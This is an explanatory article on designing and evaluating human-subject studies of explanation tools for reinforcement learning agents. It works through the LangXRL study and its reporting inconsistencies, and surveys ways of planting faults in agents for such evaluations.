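# Designing human-subject studies of explanation tools for reinforcement learning agents

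## What is being tested, and why are people needed to test it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to score higher later. Researchers have trained game players, robot controllers, recommender systems and self-driving cars this way. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell the reasons for a choice by reading the network's weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) try to supply those reasons by building explanation tools, which are software that shows people why an agent acts as it does. They usually claim that a tool helps people notice when an agent behaves wrongly, learn where it fails, or trust it only as much as it deserves. Because these claims are about people, the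 direct way to check them is a study with human participants.

### A car at a roundabout

A reinforcement learning agent might learn to drive a car through a roundabout in a simulator. At each step, perhaps ten times a second, the agent receives an observation, which includes the positions and speeds of nearby cars, the lane markings and its own speed. It then picks an action, such as braking, accelerating or steering left. The simulator advances one step and returns a reward, a number calculated from a formula the designers wrote in advance. They might give +10 for leaving at the right exit, −100 for a collision and −0.1 for every step spent waiting. An episode is one run, from the approach to the exit or crash. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from an observation, and training adjusts it over many episodes to make the total reward as large as possible.

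More exactly, the agent maximises the expected discounted return $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many training methods also estimate an action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Several explanation tools display these values or compute something from them.

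An agent of this kind can go wrong in ways that are hard to spot, partly because rewards arrive late. Suppose the car pulls out too fast and hits a van 20 steps (two seconds) later. The reward at the moment of the mistake looks normal. The −100 arrives only with the crash and, with $\gamma = 0.95$, weighs about −36 in the return counted from the mistake. Someone watching the recording sees the crash, but not which of the 20 decisions caused it. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) adds that a policy may draw on the whole history of observations, and that each decision changes what the agent observes next. The paper argues that this makes the opacity of neural networks a worse problem here than in models that judge one input at a time.

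There is also no record of the correct action at each moment, such as the right steering angle in a roundabout, to compare with what the car does. A program that sorts photographs trains on pictures that people have already labelled, so a tester can count the ones it gets wrong. The car learns only from rewards. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives this difference as one reason why categories from the rest of explainable AI fit reinforcement learning badly.

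An odd move may also be a good one. Qing and colleagues describe a navigation agent whose strange directions are a way round a traffic jam. Developers want agents that find strategies people would miss, so a move that looks wrong to a person is weak evidence of a fault. One practitioner told Wu and colleagues how hard it is to separate a bad decision from one that is "correct but sophisticated". A high average score does not rule out a fault either, since a policy can do well over thousands of episodes and still fail whenever a cyclist takes the inner lane.

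### What the tools show

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a wide range of tools, most of which belong to one of six kinds:

- Highlighted inputs, or saliency maps, mark the parts of the observation that mattered for an action. One method blurs a patch of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes.
- Clips of important moments spare the viewer hours of footage. A tool may select the situations in which the choice of action matters most, where the gap $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$ is large: joining the roundabout rather than cruising towards it.
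- Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts, such as progress and safety, and shows how much of each the agent expects from each action: $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$. The designers have to choose the parts before training starts.
- Counterfactuals show the smallest change to a situation that would have changed the action. Had the van been five metres further back, the car would have pulled out.
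- Natural-language reasons put the explanation in a sentence. Some tools fill in a template, and others learn from explanations that people wrote for the agent's actions.
- Decision trees turn the policy into a chain of yes-or-no questions. Either the tree is itself the policy, or it is a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

Any of these explanations can mislead. A tree that imitates a network shows how the tree decides, but the network may act differently in situations the imitation never covered. Sentences learned from human writers can sound plausible without accurately describing the agent, and Milani and colleagues warn that they may create unfounded trust. Saliency maps don't explain why a region mattered, so viewers have to work that out themselves.

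Few methods explain a sequence of actions, such as a botched entry to a roundabout. Saulières (2026), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 176 works with methods that explain a whole policy and 90 with methods that explain a single action, but only 13 with methods for a sequence.

### Who wants the explanation, and for what

Wu and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners who often used XRL methods at work, then built a tool, LangXRL, and tested it with 14 people. The interviewees came from recommender systems, game AI, reinforcement learning research, wind-farm control and autonomous driving. In individual 30-minute video interviews, they discussed why they wanted explanations and what they thought of the existing ones. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, reconciled their findings and identified three purposes for explanations.

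One use of explanation tools is to detect abnormal behaviour. A developer watches an agent, picks out decisions that look irrational, and checks whether sound reasoning supports them. If not, the developer can collect more training data for similar situations and correct the agent.

Developers and researchers also use explanations to assess the limitations of an algorithm or system design, rather than to examine a single bad decision. One interviewee's cars kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the policy was treating the roundabout as an ordinary junction whose traffic lights it could not find, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another interviewee, who worked on the strategy game StarCraft II, saw from a saliency map that the model was focusing on useless background, suspected a misleading reward, and changed the algorithm.

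The remaining purpose is to support end users, the people who ride in a car or work beside an agent that they had no part in building. An interviewee described a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses ahead. The human driver should leave the controls alone if the car has calculated that a collision is impossible, but brake at once if it has failed to account for the pedestrian, so the driver needs to know which has happened.

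All ten interviewees were practitioners, so the account of what end users need comes from developers. The division still matters for study design, because success at one purpose does not guarantee success at another. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives the example of an explanation built for debugging, which may serve a researcher well but do nothing to calibrate an end user's trust. A researcher who tests a debugging tool on passengers, or a passenger display on engineers, has not tested whether it works for its intended users.

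### What a study records

Studies collect two kinds of evidence from participants. Objective measures score what people do against a known answer or outcome, such as whether they found a fault the researchers had put into the agent or correctly predicted a car's next move. Self-reports record what people say about their own understanding, confidence, satisfaction or trust, usually on a rating scale. A passenger can provide both kinds by rating an explanation 6 out of 7 for clarity and deciding whether to brake for a pedestrian.

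Researchers must also decide how many of the tools each person will use. In a within-participants design, each person uses all of them, so differences between people cancel out, but what someone learns from one tool may affect their work with the next. A between-participants design avoids this carry-over by giving each person only one tool. *xSRL* (2024), a study of explanations for safety-critical agents, used a between-participants design for this reason, randomly assigning 270 people to nine conditions, with 30 in each. However, each person judged the agent both with and without its safety mechanism, so one study can mix the two designs.

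### Can a formula replace the participants?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and they are only one way to evaluate explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), as summarised by Saulières, distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation uses experts in the real task, such as the engineers who sign off the car. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formula that scores some property of the explanation, which researchers treat as a proxy for its quality.

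Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defends using a formula to evaluate explanations. He considers explanations that a separate program produces after the fact, with a logic different from the agent's own. If participants like such an explanation, or even perform better with it, that does not confirm that they understand the agent. Rosenfeld suspects that confirmation bias leads researchers to build studies that support explanations that were poor to begin with. He also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people's performance worse.

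He proposes four numbers instead. $D$ is the difference in performance between the agent's model and the logic that the explanation presents. In his example of a cancer-detection agent, a black box is right in 99.5% of cases and a readable model in 95.5%, so the designers can see that the black box is four percentage points more accurate. $R$ counts the rules in the explanation and $F$ counts the input features behind it. Each can carry a penalty for length. With a penalty of 0.005 for every rule beyond the first, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. $S$ measures stability.

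*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark for tools that rank input features by importance, gives a different reason for leaving people out. Human judges tend to favour simple and effective explanations, so relying heavily on them may reward persuasiveness. Results also vary with the testers' skill. The benchmark therefore scores fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches the actual basis of the agent's decision. It masks the features that a tool ranks as important, feeds the altered observation back to the policy, and checks whether the output changes, as it should if the ranking is right. Another score checks that a slight change to the input leaves the explanation roughly the same. *XRL-Bench* calls these scores "objective" and classes everything that involves people as "subjective", including tests that count how often people correctly predict the agent's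 decisions. In research with participants, however, such a count is an objective measure.

The worry that an explanation can be persuasive but false counts heavily against self-report and much less against objective measures. Such an explanation will do well on a satisfaction rating, but it should do badly when participants have to find a real fault, because it leads them away from the fault.

Fidelity does not establish usefulness. One of the benchmark's environments is an online basketball game in which each observation consists of 520 numbers. A tool could rank all 520 correctly and earn an excellent score without teaching its reader anything. Wu and colleagues heard a similar complaint from a practitioner whose tool kept producing statements like "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B". The practitioner called such explanations useless, though the statement may well have been accurate.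 Milani and colleagues name two properties that need user studies to assess properly: the mental effort an explanation demands, and whether it yields insight for a particular audience. Gyevnar and Towers go further and ask for evidence of actionability, which they define as the power of an explanation to affect or change what people do.

Rosenfeld's proposal still requires participants. He suggests user studies to determine how many rules a person can take in before the penalty starts and how large a value of $D$ is tolerable for a given task. He wants his metrics to inform such studies, not replace them. Formal metrics alone would also have missed the harm found in the 3,800-person result, since counting rules or features could not have revealed that the extra detail did harm. It is probably best to check an explanation's fidelity first, because researchers learn little about the agent by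 studying people who use a false explanation, and then to test whether people can use it.

### How often researchers ask people

Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning do not include a user study. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 studies and listed the lack of user studies among the field's limitations. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed, about a quarter. In the most recent count, published in October 2026 and covering papers up to 2024, Saulières found them in 55 of 238, or 23%. These last two surveys draw partly on the same literature, so their similar shares are not independent evidence, but they give no sign that user studies have become more common.

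Evaluation with people appears to be far rarer in explainable AI as a whole than in XRL. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers, of which 253 explicitly mentioned human studies, user experiments or something similar, and 128 (0.7%) contained an evaluation with people. The search depended on keywords and would have missed studies described in other terms, which may explain part of the difference from the XRL figures.

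Even the 23% figure overstates how often researchers have tested whether a tool works, because a user study may collect only opinion ratings. Gyevnar and Towers observe that XRL researchers who recruit participants commonly favour self-report. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), which asked people to identify an agent's goal, reports that only a few papers include objective questions in their surveys, though the number is growing.

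## What does a complete study look like?

Wu and colleagues built LangXRL after interviewing practitioners, then tested it by measuring both performance and opinion. In sessions of about an hour, 14 people looked for errors in trained agents, rated two explanation tools, played alongside the agents and were interviewed. The study appeared in a December 2022 preprint, and it has too few participants and its agents are too old to show which tool works best today. It remains a useful example because it contains every part of the design, along with several reporting errors that a reader can find with simple arithmetic.

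Newer tools don't always get as full a test. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) present a tool that draws cause-and-effect graphs for agents, including one that plays a strategy game. They measured the fidelity of its explanations with formulas, then collected experts' impressions in a qualitative study.

### The two tools

LangXRL hides one object at a time from the agent's observation and measures how much the probabilities of the agent's possible actions change. It records these influences in a graph that runs from one time step to the next. It then finds the object that most influenced a decision and the object that the decision most influenced, and fits both into a template. A car's explanation might read, "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian."

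These sentences appear in an interactive program. The user picks a task, an agent and a moment in the replay, and the explanation appears below the picture. The program also highlights the earlier moments that influenced the decision most. The user can open one of them, change what the agent observed, and see whether the agent acts differently.

Participants compared LangXRL with a baseline that also produces sentences but learns them from people. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) developed the baseline method for the arcade game Frogger in *Rationalization*. They recorded 12 players thinking aloud and collected 225 actions with the players' remarks about them. They used these to write a grammar that generates similar sentences, and trained a translation network to turn the game state and the agent's move into such a sentence. The output is what a human player might have said, and they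 accept that it need not reflect how the agent decided.

Wu and colleagues had already heard complaints about this approach in their earlier interviews. All three practitioners who had used explanation models trained on human remarks had seen explanations that did not fit the agent. In one case, the explanation was that a car had accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green. The practitioner doubted that the policy could reason that far ahead and suspected that the car had sped up because the road ran downhill.

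No program came with the baseline method, so participants read its output as plain text, with each action next to its explanation.

### The participants and the tasks

Seven participants were developers: four engineers, two graduate students and a professor. The other seven were end users of models that these developers had built. Participants were 21 to 47 years old, and each received a $15 gift card.

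Each participant worked on two tasks, to reduce the effect of familiarity with a particular game or simulator. In the driving task, 150 simulated cars and 30 pedestrians moved around a town. Reinforcement learning agents controlled the cars and were rewarded during training for reaching a destination quickly without a collision. The other task used only the combat from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents controlled a small team of units and fought a team run by the game's built-in AI.

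### The session

The participating developers read a tutorial and installed LangXRL on their own computers with the researchers' help. They then used both tools to search for faults and reported the decisions that looked abnormal to them. In each task, the researchers had overridden the agent's decision at 10 chosen time steps, which gave them 10 injected faults to check the reports against. An override tests whether people notice a single bad action, which is easier to define than a bad policy.

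The developers also reported some decisions that the researchers had not altered. A trained agent makes mistakes of its own, so these reports may well be correct. Other reinforcement learning practitioners therefore judged whether these decisions were abnormal. The researchers then calculated the hit rate, which is the share of injected faults that the developers reported, and the "misidentified abnormality rate", which they define as the share of reported decisions that were not abnormal. Finally, they changed the reported decisions and measured how much better the agents performed.

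For the other two purposes, assessing limitations and supporting end users, they relied partly on self-report. The developers rated on a 7-point scale whether the tool helped them pinpoint an agent's limitations. The end users, who saw the agents without overrides, rated whether they knew when the agent would work and how to collaborate with it.

All 14 participants then took an actionability test. Each participant drove one car with the keyboard while agents drove the rest, for 10 episodes, each with a random start and destination. The score was the share of episodes in which the participant reached the destination. In StarCraft II, participants controlled one unit in a team of agents for 10 episodes, and the score was the team's win rate. The researchers reasoned that people who had learned how the agents behave and where they fail would do better alongside them.

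The session closed with five more ratings and a ten-minute interview about the tool and how to improve it.

### Faults found and games won

In the driving task, the seven developers reported 94 decisions after using LangXRL. These included 61 of the 70 injected faults (10 for each developer), a hit rate of 87.1%, compared with 66.2% for the baseline. The reviewers judged 27 of the other 33 reported decisions to be abnormal as well, and six to be normal. For StarCraft II, Wu and colleagues show the detection rates only in a chart and describe the results as similar.

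The 27 extra faults come to almost four per developer, though several developers may have reported the same ones. Without the review, the study would have counted all 27 correct reports as mistakes.

After the researchers changed the decisions that developers had reported with LangXRL, the driving agents' success rate rose by 41.7 percentage points, from 20.6% to 62.3%. They report an improvement of "25.7%" for the baseline, probably also in percentage points. Part of either gain must come from undoing the overrides, so this measure is not independent of the hit rate. A later paper, *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), outlines a benchmark in which a language model uses an explanation tool to repair a deliberately broken agent, and the tool is scored only by the repaired agent's performance.

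In the actionability test, participants reached their destination in 90.3% of driving episodes after using LangXRL and in 68.4% after using the baseline. Their StarCraft II teams won 65.2% of games with LangXRL and 51.5% with the baseline.

### Ratings and interviews

Four of the closing ratings concerned faults that practitioners had found in existing explanation tools. Wu and colleagues call them simplism (the explanation leaves out the agent's reasoning), subjectivism (it doesn't match what the agent does), parochialism (it works only in some situations) and formalism (it is too abstract to understand easily). The fifth concerned whether participants liked the interface and interactions. Each cell below gives the median (the middle rating), then the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the ratings). Higher ratings are better on all five.

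| Statement, in short | Raters | LangXRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps me pinpoint limitations | 7 developers | 6.0 (5.0–6.5) | 5.0 (3.5–6.0) |
| I know when the agent works and how to collaborate with it | 7 end users | 6.0 (5.0–6.0) | 5.0 (3.5–6.0) |
| Gives enough detail about reasoning (simplism) | All 14 | 5.0 (4.25–6.0) | 3.0 (2.0–4.0) |
| Consistent with the agent's behaviour (subjectivism) | All 14 | 5.5 (5.0–6.75) | 4.0 (3.0–5.0) |
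| Reasonable in most situations (parochialism) | All 14 | 5.0 (upper end 6.0) | 5.0 (upper end 5.0) |
| Easy to understand (formalism) | All 14 | 4.5 (3.25–5.75) | 5.0 (3.25–5.75) |
| I like the interface and interactions | All 14 | 5.0 (4.25–6.0) | 3.5 (3.0–5.0) |

LangXRL's largest lead over the baseline was two full steps, on detail. The baseline did slightly better on ease of understanding, which the researchers attribute to LangXRL's extra components for showing the agent's history. The question about the interface was hardly fair, because the baseline had no interface beyond its text.

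The interviews help explain some of these ratings. Eleven of the 14 participants noticed the baseline's explanations contradicting the agent's behaviour. Four participants were given an agent trained by deep Q-learning, a method that learns action values, and all four found the baseline's explanations of it unsatisfactory. One participant, who said they knew nothing about reinforcement learning, noticed that the baseline attributed a car's acceleration to a green light when the light was red.

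Some participants also described specific limitations of the agents that they had found using LangXRL. One concluded that the driving agent always ignored bicycles coming from the right, and planned to be careful in that situation. Another noticed that StarCraft II agents rarely used information more than three time steps old, and suggested a different network architecture. These comments show more about what people learned than a rating of 6 does, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone checked them. The bicycle claim would have been easy to test by sending bicycles from the right in the simulator.

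Some participants also had trouble with LangXRL's main interactive feature, which let them edit observations. They did not know how to edit effectively, and in long episodes they often did not know which observations to change first.

### Do the numbers add up?

Readers can check many of these figures without the raw data. Seven developers with 10 faults each can find 46 or 47 faults in total, but nothing in between, so only certain percentages are possible. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check based on this for published averages of whole-number data. The reader multiplies the reported average by the sample size, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the sample size, and sees whether the result matches the reported average. The same check works for percentages.

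LangXRL's reported hit rate of 87.1% corresponds to finding 61 of 70 faults. The baseline's reported 66.2% does not match any whole number out of 70, since 46 faults would give 65.7% and 47 would give 67.1%. It would match 45 of 68, so perhaps the count omitted two faults, but Wu and colleagues do not mention any omissions.

The misidentified abnormality rate has a different problem. The paper reports 18.2% for LangXRL, which is six of the 33 reports that did not concern injected faults. But it defines the rate as a share of all reported decisions, so the figure should be six of 94, or 6.4%.

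The paper reports a rate of 30.7% for the baseline but doesn't give the counts behind it. If the rate is a share of all the developers' reports pooled, there must have been at least 75 reports, because no smaller total produces 30.7%. If 23 of those 75 were normal decisions, the proper comparison would be 6.4% against 30.7%, and LangXRL would look better than it does in the paper. If the 75 excludes the injected faults, as the 33 does, the developers made about 120 or more reports with the baseline. The published comparison of 18.2% with 30.7% is fair only if the injected faults were excluded from both rates.

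The gains in the abstract are harder to explain:

| Comparison | Scores (LangXRL, baseline) | Difference in points | Relative gain | Gain in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults found, driving | 87.1%, 66.2% | 20.9 | about 32% | 20.9% |
| Driving episodes completed | 90.3%, 68.4% | 21.9 | about 32% | 25.1% |
| StarCraft II games won | 65.2%, 51.5% | 13.7 | about 27% | 16.9% |

The 20.9% is a difference in percentage points on one of the two tasks. The abstract describes it as "20.9% more abnormal behaviors and limitations", but the developers only rated limitations, and nobody counted them. The 25.1% and 16.9% match neither the difference in percentage points nor the relative gain. The abstract attributes them to end users, but all 14 participants took the test, so they may describe a subgroup whose scores the paper doesn't give separately.

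The four scores from the actionability test also fail the whole-number check. Fourteen people playing 10 episodes each makes 140 episodes, and no whole number out of 140 gives 90.3%, 68.4%, 65.2% or 51.5%. Nor does any whole number out of 70, the total if only seven people's results counted.

The ratings are more consistent with the number of raters. With seven raters, a median has to be a whole number, and the usual method of calculating quartiles gives whole or half numbers. With 14 raters, medians can end in .5 and quartiles in .25 or .75. Every value in the ratings table fits this pattern. Another oddity is that the remark about bicycles comes from "P15" in a study of 14 people. Someone may have dropped out after the researchers assigned the numbers.

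Mistakes like these are common. Of 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could check, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed a reporting error in every one. An impossible figure shows that there is an error, but not what the correct value is. The direction of the LangXRL results is probably correct, because a misprint of a few points would not eliminate a gap of 14 or 22, but the exact size of the advantage is unreliable.

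### What the paper leaves open

Every participant used both tools, but Wu and colleagues don't report in which order. They usually mention the baseline first, though participants may not have used it first. They also don't say whether the 10 faults in a task were the same for both tools.

Together these omissions could matter a great deal. Suppose the developers used the baseline first, found about 46 of the 70 faults, and then searched the same replay with LangXRL. They would have needed only 15 of the remaining 24 to reach 61, and some of those might have turned up on a second search with any tool. Practice could also raise the driving scores, since people who have steered a car through 10 episodes with a keyboard are likely to do better in the next 10. If LangXRL came first, these effects would have favoured the baseline, and LangXRL's true advantage would be larger than reported. Researchers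 have standard ways to balance the order, but the paper mentions none.

The number of time steps that the developers searched is also missing. Ten faults are much easier to find among 50 decisions than among 5,000. Without the number of time steps, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate, the share of normal decisions that people wrongly report as faults.

The timetable is also puzzling. If everyone played 10 episodes in each task after each tool, each person played 40 episodes. The session lasted about an hour and the interview took ten minutes, leaving about 50 minutes for the episodes, tutorial, installation, fault search and ratings. Either the episodes were very short or some people played fewer than 40, which might also explain the impossible percentages.

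The paper reports no significance test, a calculation of how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the tools were equally good. The 70 chances to find a fault are not independent, because they come from seven people, and a sharp-eyed developer will find more faults with any tool. A simple test would count how many of the seven did better with LangXRL, but the paper doesn't give the individual scores needed for this. If all seven did better, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance, in either direction, would be $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or about 1.6%. If six did, it would be 12.5%, which researchers would not normally accept as evidence of a difference.

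It also doesn't describe any check that participants understood the tools. A later paper, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, describes a survey that excluded anyone who got both comprehension questions wrong and used a hidden timer to record how long each answer took.

A larger problem for the comparison is that the two tools differed in many ways. LangXRL had a replay, highlighted history and editable observations, while the baseline was plain text. Rachum and colleagues, who cite the study in their survey of earlier work, accordingly describe its gains as being over a "static-text baseline". The tools' sentences also came from different sources. The original baseline learned from people playing Frogger, and Wu and colleagues do not say whose remarks trained it for driving or StarCraft II. Poor training might explain why it mistook a red light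 for a green one.

The study still gives fair evidence that developers can use LangXRL to find most faults of this kind, as well as real faults that nobody planted. It suggests that LangXRL as a whole helped these 14 people more than a page of plain text did. It cannot show that LangXRL's explanations were responsible, because participants never saw the same sentences without the replay, highlights and editing.

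## How are faults planted in an agent?

Researchers usually plant the faults themselves, because they need to know what the faults are to score participants' searches. Wu and colleagues overrode agents' decisions at 10 time steps. Other researchers have hidden part of an agent's input, changed its surroundings after training, switched it to a second policy when a certain event occurs, or put errors into its training code. Participants have to notice something different with each method, and a tool that helps them find one kind of fault may be useless for another.

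Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, borrow a distinction from software engineering that helps compare these methods. A failure is a decision that the user can see and considers inadequate, and a fault is the erroneous reasoning behind it. A car that pulls out in front of a van has failed, and the fault may be that its policy ignores vehicles in the outer lane. The same car could drive for hours without failing if the outer lane stayed empty.

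| What researchers change | Correct answer | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The action at chosen time steps | Those time steps | The participant notices isolated wrong actions |
| The input, by hiding part of it during training | The hidden part | The participant knows what the policy ignores |
| The surroundings, after training | The change | The participant can tell what upset the agent |
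| The policy in control, when a trigger occurs | The trigger | The participant can find the conditions for bad behaviour |
| The training code | The errors in the code | The participant can trace poor learning to its cause |

### Overriding single decisions

Overrides require no retraining, so researchers can plant as many as they like in a trained agent's run. They also know exactly when each one occurs.

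The difficulty lies in explaining an action that the policy did not choose. LangXRL, the tool that Wu and colleagues tested, scores the influence of object $i$ on a decision at time $t$ as

$$I_t^i = D_{JS}\left[\pi(\cdot\mid\tau_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tau_t^{-i})\right].$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid\tau_t)$ is the policy's probability for each possible action after the observations $\tau_t$, and $\tau_t^{-i}$ is the same history with object $i$ masked in the latest observation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{JS}$, measures how much the action probabilities differ between the two histories. The formula does not include the action that the car carries out.

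Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the policy strongly favours braking, but the researchers override it and make the car accelerate. Masking the pedestrian changes the policy's action probabilities greatly, so LangXRL selects the pedestrian as the main influence. It then fills in a sentence template that includes the current decision. If the template uses the policy's choice, the participant reads that the car is braking to avoid a pedestrian while the picture shows it speeding up. If it uses the overridden action, the participant reads that the car is accelerating to avoid a pedestrian, which is absurd. Either sentence reveals the fault without teaching the participant how the policy goes wrong.

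This is an inference from the published method, because Wu and colleagues don't specify which action went into the template at the overridden steps. If it is right, the test is more like spotting a stuck accelerator than a badly learned policy. In Khanna and colleagues' terms, an override creates a failure without a fault in the policy. When a policy has learned to ignore pedestrians, the policy itself selects acceleration, and a faithful explanation of that choice will be consistent with the action. The participant then has to notice that the explanation leaves out the pedestrian, which is much harder than spotting an override.

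The clash may also have biased the comparison between the two tools. The baseline imitates human players' remarks about a move, so it would tend to produce a justification for an overridden move, while LangXRL would expose it. This difference could explain some of the gap between their hit rates, but not the 27 unplanned faults that developers found with LangXRL, because the policy chose those actions itself.

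As a simple control, researchers could show some participants only the replay, with the policy's preferred action printed beside the actual one. If they find the overrides as easily as participants with the full tool, the explanations added nothing. Alternatively, researchers could retrain the policy until it prefers the wrong action in the chosen situations, so that the explanation and the action agree.

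### Hiding part of the input

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, planted a fault in the policy itself. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player's ship shoots at approaching aliens. One agent saw the whole screen. For the other, they masked the region containing the ship, so it had to learn without seeing its own position. It needed 160 million game steps to become good enough, and its final average score was almost the same as the normal agent's.

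The researchers had tried other faults first. With half the screen covered, the agent played only in the visible half. An agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. People would have spotted either of these faults easily. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. An agent that could not see the aliens never learned to play well.

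The tool generates an altered game image, close to the current one, in which the agent would act differently, and highlights the changes. The baseline searched 25 million frames of recorded play for a similar situation in which the agent chose a different action.

Sixty people took part, 30 with each method, none of them experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent clearing the screen. The researchers told them that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning. Participants said which agent they thought it was, or that they couldn't tell, and then which of four things it couldn't detect: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After a tutorial, they studied explanations of 20 moments, 10 for each agent, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original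 two questions again.

| Answer | Generated images: before | After | Nearest frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 (33%) | 2 (7%) | 9 (30%) | 9 (30%) |
| Couldn't tell | 3 (10%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (7%) | 7 (23%) |

The rise from 57% to 90% is in the share of participants who picked the flawed agent out of two, which a guesser would do half the time. The share who named the flaw itself, blindness to the ship, rose from 0% to 60% with the generated images. For the nearest frames, Olson and colleagues chart which objects participants thought each agent attended to, and the chart points to the right flaw, but far more weakly.

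None of the 30 people chose the right part at first, though seven or eight would have been right if they had all picked one of the four at random. Presumably they had watched the ship dodge every bullet and concluded that the agent must be able to see the ship.

Olson and colleagues report two different p-values, 0.0011 and $10^{-9}$, for what appears to be the same rise. Their test assumes two separate groups, but the same 30 people answered both times. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on which individuals changed their minds, so the improvement is still convincing. Olson and colleagues also claim at one point that the nearest frames significantly improved identification, but their counts contradict this.

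The generated images worked because the ship never moved in any image made for the flawed agent. The nearest frames came from real games in which the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. Some of these frames also differed so much from the original moment that they confused participants. All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, even those in the group whose answers got worse.

However, the fault suited the tool, because images showing which on-screen changes would alter an action are a good way to reveal that the agent ignores one object. The researchers also adjusted a setting of the image generator for the flawed agent to make the changes easy to see. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the tool would do with another kind of fault, such as a policy learned from a badly designed reward.

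### Changing the surroundings after training

A policy's faults may not show until its environment changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trained four agents to make coffee in a small grid world whose layout stayed the same throughout training. The researchers deliberately overfitted the agents to that layout, so the agents coped badly with any other. The researchers then removed, moved or obstructed an object and recorded what happened. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee.

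The 70 participants watched a video of each failed or inefficient attempt and saw four still images from it. For 37 participants, each still came with a generated picture of what the agent would have expected to see before taking the correct action. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases to say what had changed, so a random guess had a 1-in-16 chance of being correct.

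| Change | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% | 24.0 |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% | 53.2 |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% | 34.9 |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% | 41.4 |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% | 38.3 |

The hardest fault to diagnose is also the most typical of machine learning. An agent had learned to depend on an object that the recipe didn't need, so it failed when that object was missing. Similarly, a self-driving car that learned to turn at a billboard might miss its exit once the billboard is gone. People struggle to find the fault because they look for a missing ingredient, when everything the recipe needs is present.

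The correct answer here is a fact about the kitchen, so participants can be right just by noticing that an object has moved, without understanding why this confused the agent. The tool also shows the expected scene next to the actual one, so part of the task is spotting the difference between two pictures.

### Switching policies on a trigger

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) made a faulty driving agent by combining two policies. The first drives normally on a simulated highway seen from above. The second takes over once the car is in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and it tries to hit other vehicles. Participants have to identify both conditions that trigger the switch. The researchers wanted to imitate an agent that meets a situation outside its training.

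The ASQ-IT tool searches recorded drives. The user chooses a starting position, an end position and any constraint on what happens in between from drop-down menus, and receives up to four matching clips at a time. For example, a user might search for drives that start in lane 1 behind a car and end in lane 4. The baseline, HIGHLIGHTS, offered 40 clips in order of importance, and users could only step through them.

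Thirteen graduate students who had completed at least one course in AI or machine learning took part in individual sessions of about 45 minutes. They thought aloud with the paper's first author present. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS. The researchers assigned more people to ASQ-IT because they mainly wanted to see how people wrote queries.

The students began with a different faulty agent, which moved to the top lane after its trigger. They used their tool to pick that trigger from four options. Next, they watched two videos of the crashing agent and suggested possible triggers without the tool. Finally, they checked their suggestions with the tool and chose one answer. An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly correct one 1, and the exact trigger 3. In the second task, listing the exact trigger among several suggestions scored 2.

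| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Mean score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |

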